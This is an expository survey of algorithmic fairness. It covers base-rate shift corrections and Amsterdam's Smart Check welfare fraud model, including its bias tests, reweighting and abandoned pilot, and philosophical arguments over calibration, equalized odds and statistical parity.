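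Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's base rate separately, using two established methods. Black-box shift estimation is essentially the formula above. Expectation–maximization starts with a guess at the base rate, adjusts every score to fit it, and takes the average adjusted score as the next guess, repeating until the estimate settles. They recommend expectation–maximization when the scores are well calibrated and black-box shift estimation when the model may be less reliable. In their experiments, the two methods gave almost the same results with at least 500 new cases per group.

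An outsider may have the opposite problem, knowing the base rates but not the error rates. In *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) imagine a health insurer that uses a secret classifier to flag customers as at risk of diabetes. The insurer publishes only the number of people flagged in each American state, while government agencies publish the true rates of diabetes. Sabato and Yom-Tov show how to calculate the smallest combination of error and unfairness consistent with such figures. They define unfairness as the share of people whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline.

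If a model has the same error rates in both groups, the gap in selection rates divided by the gap in base rates equals TPR − FPR. In the mortgage example, this ratio is 9.3 / 23.3 = 0.4 for the equal-error model. That value is possible, so an outsider could not rule out that the model satisfies equalized odds. For the calibrated model, the ratio is 46.7 / 23.3 = 2. TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, so the outsider would know, without seeing any individual decisions, that the model's error rates differ between groups.

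A wide range of selection rates is compatible with equal error rates when there are only two groups. If the groups are 50 states, one TPR and one FPR would have to fit 50 selection rates, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Sabato and Yom-Tov likewise warn that their bounds can be very loose when nearly everyone belongs to one of two groups.

### Correcting the gap with TAP-GPPS

Asiaee and Aryan also propose a way to restore statistical parity after base rates change, without waiting for new outcomes. They call it TAP-GPPS, short for target-aware post-processing under group-conditional prior probability shift. It has three steps:

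1. Estimate each group's new base rate from the features of new applicants.
2. Adjust each person's score to the new base rate. If the old and new base rates are p and p′, the odds implied by the score change by a factor of [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)].
3. Set a separate threshold for each group so that the selection rates are equal. Of the selection rates that allow this, choose the one with the lowest estimated error.

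Suppose a model gives a young applicant a score of 50 per cent, and 30 per cent of young workers in its test data repaid. If that base rate has since fallen to 10 per cent, the applicant's odds of repaying fall from 1:1 to 7:27, and the new score is 21 per cent. An experienced applicant with the same original score, whose group's base rate has risen from 30 per cent to one third, has a new score of 54 per cent.

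The main test used synthetic data with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 in training, which then swapped between the groups. Asiaee and Aryan compared four approaches:

| | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Separate thresholds, original scores | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS, expectation–maximization | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
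| Thresholds chosen using true outcomes | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

TAP-GPPS reduced the selection-rate gap by about four fifths and lowered accuracy by just under 2 percentage points. But it made the model less fair by two other measures, raising the equalized-odds gap to five times its original size and increasing the difference in PPV.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the separate thresholds. They reduced the gap to 0.023 without any adjustment to the scores, and the further fall to 0.020 with the adjustment is much smaller than the variation between runs. The adjustment in the second step raises or lowers all the scores in a group without changing their order, so a bank that wants to approve the top 40 per cent of each group will choose the same people with or without it. The adjustment only helps the bank decide what percentage to approve and estimate how many mistakes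 it will make.

Asiaee and Aryan also tested the method on Adult, a standard dataset of American incomes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They resampled the data to produce three different pairs of base rates:

| Base rates in use | Selection-rate gap, original model | Selection-rate gap, TAP-GPPS | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
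| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | – | 0.806 |

Accuracy fell by half a percentage point when the base rates were close together and by 2.5 points when they were 25 points apart. In the first row, unequal base rates can't fully explain the original model's selection-rate gap. The base rates differed by just 5 points, so with equal error rates the gap could not have been more than 5 points. It was about 15, so the model's error rates must also have differed between men and women.

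TAP-GPPS uses the sensitive attribute twice, to estimate the base rates and to apply the thresholds. An outside auditor could estimate the base rates with age data that the bank's model never receives. But a bank that must ignore age can't apply separate thresholds for different ages, and the Institute's ban on using race directly in risk profiles in the Netherlands would rule out separate thresholds by race.

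## Amsterdam's welfare screening model in testing and in use

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers read every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to use the model for the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of the investigations would find wrongdoing.

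Smart Check did not use nationality or sex. It failed the city's fairness test at first, passed after a correction, and failed again when the city used it on new applicants. Most of the published figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. The tests did not exactly reproduce all of the city's earlier figures, but the results were similar.

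### How the model worked

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process. This is a case of selective labels, because the city had mostly investigated people whom someone already suspected. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

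The Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age. But in March 2022 the committee called on the city to end the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

### The city's measure of fairness

Amsterdam chose to compare groups by false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) recommends looking at false positives when a model is punitive. The city rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value) because it thought that measure was too narrowly focused on efficiency.

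The false positive share differs from the false positive rate (FPR), which counts only people who don't warrant investigation. If p is the base rate, the share of a group who do warrant investigation, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

The city's measure therefore changes with the base rate even when the FPR stays the same. Suppose a model has an FPR of 30 per cent in each of two groups, and investigation is warranted for 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. The model wrongly flags 27 per cent of everyone in the first group and 18 per cent of everyone in the second. It is biased against the first group by the city's measure, although people who don't warrant investigation are equally likely to be flagged in both groups.

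One practical advantage of the measure is that an organisation can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags, whereas the FPR also requires knowing how many of the others don't warrant investigation.

### The first test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

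The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which is unusual. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. Overall, though, Lighthouse Reports found more bias against vulnerable groups in the model than in the caseworkers' decisions.

### Where the 18-point gap came from

For the first model, Lighthouse published several rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The base rates and true positive rates (TPRs) in the last two rows can be calculated from the others.

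| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| FPR | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| TPR | 44% | 59% |

Among Dutch applicants, false positives were 13.70 per cent of the group. Dividing that by the false positive rate gives 0.53, the share who did not warrant investigation, so the base rate is 47 per cent. The model flagged 34.58 per cent of the group, so it correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88 per cent. Dividing that by the base rate gives a true positive rate of 44 per cent.

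The methodology doesn't name the dataset behind these figures. The non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch share, which matches the result of the first test, but the base rates look more like those in the training data, where over half the cases were investigation-worthy. If the figures do come from the training data, they describe people the city had already chosen to investigate, not ordinary applicants.

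The selection rates differ by 18.5 percentage points. By the gap formula, if the model had the Dutch applicants' error rates in both groups, the difference in base rates would produce a gap of

(0.597 − 0.470) × (0.444 − 0.259) = 0.024

or 2.4 points. With the non-Dutch applicants' error rates it would produce 1.9 points. At fixed error rates, then, unequal base rates account for only about 2 of the 18 points. The other 16 arise because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants with the same outcome.

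Unequal base rates may still have contributed to the 16-point gap, because they can accompany unequal error rates, as they do in the calibrated mortgage model. Among Dutch applicants, 60 per cent of those flagged and 40 per cent of those not flagged warranted investigation. If the same percentages had held for non-Dutch applicants, the model would have had to flag 97 per cent of them to match their base rate, a gap of 62 points. The real gap of 16 points lies between 2 and 62, so neither simple assumption describes this model.

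The model was also weak. It correctly classified 60 per cent of Dutch applicants and 58 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have correctly classified slightly more of that group than the model did.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the model's nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some cases count more than others when the model learns. It gave more weight to Western applicants who warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who didn't, and less weight to the rest.

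This makes the groups' base rates more alike in the training data. Suppose 47 per cent of Western cases and 60 per cent of non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. Multiplying the weights of these cases by 1.14 in the Western group and 0.89 in the non-Western group, and adjusting the weights of the remaining cases to match, gives both groups a base rate of about 53.5 per cent. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat features typical of non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

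Reweighting makes the most sense if the records overstate how often non-Western applicants' cases warrant investigation. The city found little sign of this when it checked its caseworkers, since they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

After reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Men were still more likely than women to be false positives, and the city had not tried to change that. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

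A model with equal false positive shares can still flag people who have done nothing wrong at different rates in each group. With base rates of 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch ones, a model that wrongly flags 13.7 per cent of each group has FPRs of 26 and 34 per cent respectively. That model would be fair by the city's measure.

Reweighting also affected groups that the city wasn't trying to help. The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and the difference grew after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the correction might leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found a related risk in simulations, where reweighting did the most harm to small groups with high base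 rates. Because neither overall accuracy nor parity measures reveal this harm, the paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

### Whether reducing one gap must widen another

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse calls this trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, and concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

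The theorems show that an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all the tests at once, so some gap must remain. But a model that is far from satisfying any of them may still be able to improve on all of them.

The first model's published rates can be used to test the claim. Suppose the city withdrew a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants by lottery. Alternatively, suppose it found better data and halved the number of false positives and false negatives in each group. The gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points, would be as follows:

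| | First model | A quarter of non-Dutch flags withdrawn | Half as many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| FPR | 18.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| TPR | 14.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Share of unflagged people who warrant investigation | 11.9 | 15.2 | 5.8 |

The lottery reduces the gap in false positive rates without widening the gap in selection rates or in how often flags are wrong, the two measures that Lighthouse expected to get worse. But it widens the gap among unflagged people and makes the model less useful. Halving the mistakes narrows all six gaps, even though the base rates are still 47 and 60 per cent.

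Lighthouse's conclusion is closer to the truth for a developer who can't make the model more accurate. Elzayn and Goldin's identity shows that at a fixed level of accuracy, reducing their measure of imbalance increases their measure of miscalibration. But the identity applies only to those two weighted totals, not to every pair of fairness measures. This particular correction helped migrants and harmed parents, but none of these theorems implies that helping migrants must harm parents.

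### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city entered Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. In the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. The city also expected fewer needless investigations. The model's output was only advisory. One employee would check whether a flagged application warranted investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

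Lighthouse dates the live pilot to June to August 2023, while the register gives April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The pattern of wrongful flags also reversed:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
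| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse describes the false positive share as "substantially higher" for Dutch applicants than for immigrants.

The case therefore supports Bargh and colleagues' warning that a model can pass a fairness test before release and fail it in use, even if it does not use the sensitive attribute. The city had checked its training data and had also tried the model on a year of real applications.

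### What could explain the reversal

Lighthouse has a likely explanation for the excess of flags, but not for the reversal in the bias. The model learned from data in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose the base rate was 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent in use, and people with the same outcome had the same mix of features in both. A score of 56 per cent, if calibrated on the training data, would then mean only about a 9 per cent chance that an application was investigation-worthy. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

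A change in base rates could reverse the disparity on the city's measure, because the false positive share depends on them, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares at base rates of 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, its FPR must have been 1.31 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose those rates carried over to the pilot, and 5 per cent of Dutch applicants warranted investigation. Dutch applicants would have the higher false positive share only if more than 28 per cent of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the base rate were low in both groups, the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often, whereas in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

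The difference between men and women supports the same conclusion. If fewer than 18 per cent of men warranted investigation, the model's FPRs for men and women must have differed, because unequal base rates alone could not have made women 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the women and 16.4 per cent of the men, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to more than 7 points. Other possible causes are a change in the kinds of people applying and a change in how staff judged the flagged applications. Staff judgement matters because a "false positive" here means that an employee disagreed with the model, so the label can reflect the employee's standards as well as the applicant's conduct.

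### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

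After the journalists published their findings, a spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The spokesperson also said that Amsterdam had long tried to base its welfare policy on trust, but that national law obliges municipalities to punish people.

When the pilot ended, screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice with biased results. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

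## Whether disparities caused by base rates are unfair

When base rates differ, no informative yes/no classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, so every useful lending model is unfair to some extent under Bargh and colleagues' definition. Philosophers disagree about whether violating one of these criteria is unfair in itself, is only evidence of some other unfairness, or has no bearing on fairness.

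### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven tests, including statistical parity, equal error rates, equal positive predictive values (PPVs) and calibration within groups. The question is whether a predictor that fails one of them must be unfair to people because of their group, meaning that group membership causes or explains how it treats them. Hedden argues as follows:

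- If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a test, fairness does not require passing that test.
- A certain predictor of coin tosses is perfectly fair.
- That predictor can fail ten of the eleven tests, all except calibration within groups.
- Fairness therefore does not require passing any of those ten.

In the example, each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each has a label that accurately states its chance. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. The predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.

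Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In Room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125, so 9 + 1 = 10 of the 20 get heads. In Room B, 10 people have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4, so 6 + 4 = 10 of the 20 get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predictor says heads) | 60% | 50% |
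| True positive rate (TPR) | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, because 75 per cent of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the same pattern holds for the other labels. The base rate is also the same in both rooms, but everything else in the table differs. The predictor makes fewer mistakes in Room A because the coins' chances of landing heads are further from 0.5 there.

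Hedden is more tentative about calibration. If the same score meant a different chance of heads in each room, anyone using the scores would have to take the room into account, and Hedden thinks this would be treating people differently because of their group. But calibration may conflict with the requirement that a predictor ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all we know is that every coin in Room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in Room B a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can then give calibrated scores. If the two requirements do conflict, Hedden would rather keep calibration and let the predictor use group membership.

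The bank in the equal-error mortgage model can face the same choice. If it knows only whether applicants have savings, experienced workers with savings have a 54 per cent chance of repaying, while young workers with savings have a 21 per cent chance. The bank can't give scores that are calibrated for both groups without using age.

### Whether people are like coins

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes an objection she developed with three colleagues. They accept that the coin predictor is fair, but deny that we can learn much about machine learning from it. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin many times. A bank can't learn an applicant's chance of repaying a mortgage that way, so it judges the applicant by whether other people repaid theirs. Hertweck and her colleagues argue that the tests Hedden rejects might still be necessary for fairness when predictions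 are based on other people's outcomes.

Hedden's example can be changed to meet this objection. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, imagines that the coins come from factory runs and each label shows how other coins from the same run have landed. Predictions about one person's coin then depend on other people's coins, but the predictor still seems fair. Hedden also describes a version with real behaviour, such as loan repayment, in which a calibrated model scores people randomly assigned to rooms.

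A more important difference is that room membership doesn't affect anyone's coin, whereas race, sex and age affect people's incomes and opportunities. Hedden acknowledges this and replies that one possible case is enough to show that a test is not necessary for fairness. That is correct, but the case is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If someone divided these 40 people at random into two rooms of 20, Room A would get exactly this set about once in 138 billion attempts. When two large real groups differ this much, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the cause may involve injustice.

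### Grant's defence of equalized odds

The philosopher David Gray Grant argues that fairness does require a form of equalized odds. His version compares people by whether they were qualified at the time of the decision, while the usual version compares them by what eventually happened to them. In the coin example, we could call people qualified if their coins are more likely to land heads than tails. The predictor's guess is heads for all 22 of these people and tails for the other 18, so it makes no mistakes about who is qualified, and the example doesn't count against Grant's version.

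Grant uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for what happens to people who are qualified but can't show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Someone in a poor neighbourhood may be certain to repay a loan but have the same features as neighbours who won't.

The calibrated mortgage model may be unfair in this way. It rejects 1,800 young workers who have no steady income, 90 of whom would repay. Two explanations fit these figures:

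- Each of the 1,800 had a 5 per cent chance of repaying, and 90 were lucky. The bank then rejected nobody who was a good risk at the time.
- The 90 were always going to repay, perhaps because relatives would have helped them, but the bank couldn't tell. The bank then rejected 45 per cent of the qualified young workers. If the same was true of experienced workers, it rejected only 6.5 per cent of those who were qualified.

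The bank's repayment records would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the bank would need to learn more about the people it rejected.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Long imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and in each section, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

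| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that the grading was unfair to his section, because students there who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B as those in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, since the teacher would have graded his paper the same way. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair. Filbert can still complain that his own grade is wrong.

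In this example, only the Bs are equally reliable in both sections. An A is correct 90 per cent of the time in Section 1 and 60 per cent in Section 2, so the grades aren't fully calibrated. Correcting this doesn't weaken Long's argument. For an A to be 90 per cent reliable in both sections, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs in Section 2, and about 49 per cent of the papers there that deserve an A would get a B.

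The comparison with social groups is weaker. Moving Filbert to another section wouldn't change his paper, but a young worker who had been born earlier might have a steady income by now, so that worker has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long could answer that the reason is the income and not the bank's error rates. But then the fairness of the bank's procedure depends on assuming that the bank is not responsible for the difference in income.

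Long also explains why equal error rates can look like equal opportunity. Suppose 150 people are known to be suitable for a caving trip and 30 of them must stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a 20 per cent chance of exclusion, whether they are a man or a woman. When the organisers know who is suitable, fairness requires equal exclusion rates among suitable men and women. But a lender doesn't know who will repay, and usually has to apply different standards to different groups to equalise their error rates.

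### What a calibrated score means for one person

Hedden and Long both value calibration because it seems to make a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people who differ in race, age and sex. Among those people, the outcome occurs at these rates:

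| Group with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Black people | 80% |
| White people | 80% |
| 35-year-olds | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Men | 92.5% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. For Emily, a white woman aged 20, it could mean a chance of 80, 67.5 or 70 per cent, depending on which group we use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race can't solve this problem, because it doesn't establish that race is the right group to use for Emily.

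We also can't require calibration in every possible group, because the scores of any imperfect predictor would not be calibrated in a group made up only of the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up the person's chance directly and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

Hu's objection weakens the argument for calibration but, as Hu accepts, does not show that calibration is useless. A loan officer still has a reason to distrust the equal-error model's positive predictions for young applicants, even if age is not the best reference class for any of them.

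Calibration also can't guarantee fairness. Fleisher describes the philosopher Benjamin Eva's example of a bank that scores applicants by postcode to exclude Black people. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated by race despite the bank's purpose.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen compares algorithms with ordinary decisions such as hiring. He argues that in those decisions we don't take a lack of calibration to entail unfair bias. Suppose 80 per cent of the local graduates whom an interviewer rates as "strong" do well in the job, but only 70 per cent of the foreign graduates with that rating do. Most people wouldn't conclude from this alone that the interviewer was biased. If so, defenders of calibration have to explain why an algorithm with the same record would be unfair. They could reply that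 employers rarely calculate such figures for interviewers, so we may tolerate these disparities because we don't know about them.

### Base rate tracking

Eva denies that fairness requires calibration, partly because errors at different scores can cancel out. In an example about car insurance, a score of 5 per cent overstates the risk of older drivers more than that of younger ones, while a score of 10 per cent errs in older drivers' favour. Eva concludes that the scores are fair to older drivers as a group. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an older driver who gets the score that overstates the risk.

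Eva's own proposal is base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

average score₀ − average score₁ = p₀ − p₁

One view is that a predictor should treat groups differently as much as they really differ, but no more. Giving two groups the same average score would therefore be unfair if one group is riskier.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that a score calibrated within groups always satisfies base rate tracking, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. A score can also satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. If the bank gave every experienced worker a score of 53 per cent and every young worker a score of 30 per cent, both averages would be 20 points too high, but the difference between them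 would still equal the difference in base rates.

Base rate tracking still conflicts with equalized odds, which for scores means the two balance conditions. With a₁ again for the average score among repayers and a₀ for the average among non-repayers, in any group

average score − p = a₀ − p × (a₀ + 1 − a₁)

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same in both groups, and equalized odds requires each of a₀ and a₁ to be the same in both. The two groups must then have the same p unless the term in brackets is zero, which happens only if prediction is perfect, with all non-repayers scoring 0 and all repayers scoring 1. Stewart and colleagues also prove the result for a version of base rate tracking that uses ratios instead of differences.

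The theorem strengthens the result of Kleinberg and colleagues by replacing calibration with a weaker requirement. But not every requirement weaker than calibration creates a conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes one, Spanning, that follows from calibration but is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

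Base rate tracking has counterexamples too. Fleisher imagines a city that has to decide which homes need treatment for lead paint. The problem is more common in Black people's homes. Because missing a case could poison a child and treatment is relatively cheap, the city gives every home the highest risk score and treats them all. The scores violate both calibration and base rate tracking, yet nobody seems to have a reasonable complaint.

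### Failed tests as evidence

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that calibration, unlike error rates, concerns what we should believe about the people being scored. Fairness usually concerns how we act, so Hellman considers equal accuracy a poor measure of it. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. If the ratio differs, someone may be treating a mistake as more serious when it affects one group than when it affects the other.

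| | FPR / FNR | FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-error model | Experienced: 1.0 | Young: 1.0 |
| Calibrated model | Experienced: 5.9 | Young: 0.1 |
| COMPAS | Black defendants: 1.6 | White defendants: 0.5 |

Among experienced workers, the calibrated model misclassifies 38 per cent of those who won't repay and 6.5 per cent of those who will. Among young workers, it misclassifies 5 per cent of those who won't repay and 45 per cent of those who will. But unequal base rates can produce unequal ratios between the two kinds of error without any bias, so the bank, which applies the same rule to everyone, may still care equally about both groups. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The cause might be biased data, for example, or a model that adds to an earlier injustice.

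Fleisher extends this approach to all the statistical tests. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a guilty person may have worn gloves and an innocent person's weapon may have been stolen. Similarly, a failed test can be evidence of unfairness even if some fair systems fail it and some unfair systems pass. An auditor should work out what a fair system would probably produce in the circumstances, then compare the actual results with that.

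Knowing the base rates changes how strongly a gap in approval rates suggests bias in the model. An auditor who knows that a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young ones repay should expect some gap even from a model with equal error rates. The equal-error model's gap of 9 points is therefore weak evidence of bias in the model. A gap of 30 points would be stronger evidence, because a model with equal error rates can't produce a gap larger than the 23 points between the base rates.

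Unequal base rates may themselves be evidence of unfairness. Fleisher attributes the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white Americans to unjust social conditions, probably including unequal economic opportunity and biased arrests. He therefore regards COMPAS's unequal false positive rates as important evidence about the justice system, even though the scores are calibrated.

Changing a model so that it passes a test may therefore remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. A developer could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. Black defendants would be no better off, and more white defendants would have misleading scores.

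### When a base rate reflects past injustice

The strongest argument for statistical parity is that acting on an accurate prediction can make an old injustice worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of lending in the United States, where Black people on average earn and own less than white people, partly because of past discrimination. A bank that predicts repayment accurately may therefore reject Black applicants more often. Those it rejects may be unable to buy a home, which makes it harder for them to build the wealth they need to qualify for the next loan.

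Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and argues that anyone dealing with victims of an injustice has a moral reason not to carry it further, though other reasons can outweigh this one. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson instead emphasizes the consequences of inequality along lines such as race, and argues that banks should care about whether their algorithms perpetuate it.

Equalized odds and calibration can't fully account for past injustice, because both compare predictions with outcomes that the injustice has already affected. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria even if one group repays less often only because earlier lenders discriminated against it. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates even when repayment rates differ.

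The argument supports narrowing the gap in approval rates more clearly than it supports eliminating it. If the groups would have repaid equally often without the injustice, an accurate bank would have approved them at roughly equal rates. If their repayment rates would still have differed somewhat, it is unclear why approval rates should be exactly equal.

The argument also depends on why the group has a lower base rate. Bargh and colleagues treat young workers as disadvantaged, but if they repay less often only because they are at the start of their careers, most of them will later benefit from being experienced, whereas people's race doesn't change as they age. The same approval rates of 43 and 34 per cent could therefore be acceptable for two age groups but objectionable for two racial groups.

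### When equal selection harms the group it is meant to help

A loan that a borrower can't repay may leave the borrower worse off than a rejection. To give young workers the same approval rate as experienced ones, a bank using the calibrated model would have to approve about 933 more young workers, all without a steady income, and only about 47 would repay. If the bank instead lowered the experienced workers' approval rate to 10 per cent, it would reject 2,800 more of them, including 1,540 who would have repaid, and no additional young workers would get loans.

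Equal selection can also take help away from a disadvantaged group. Long imagines officials using COMPAS to give a cash payment to everyone at high risk of rearrest. In ProPublica's data, 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants had a higher-risk score. If the officials lowered the share of Black defendants who were paid to 35 per cent, nearly 900 Black defendants would lose the payment. Long uses the example to discuss equal false positive rates, which would also require a higher threshold for Black defendants.

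These examples show that equal selection is a poor rule to apply everywhere, but they don't refute the argument from past injustice. Approving loans for people who will default is a bad way to help them. A bank could instead offer smaller loans, or a government could guarantee the loans or help with the deposit.

### Fair predictions and unfair decisions

Hedden separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. If a young worker really has a 10 per cent chance of repaying a mortgage, a score of 10 per cent may be a fair prediction. It doesn't follow that the bank should reject the worker, or that society has been fair to them.

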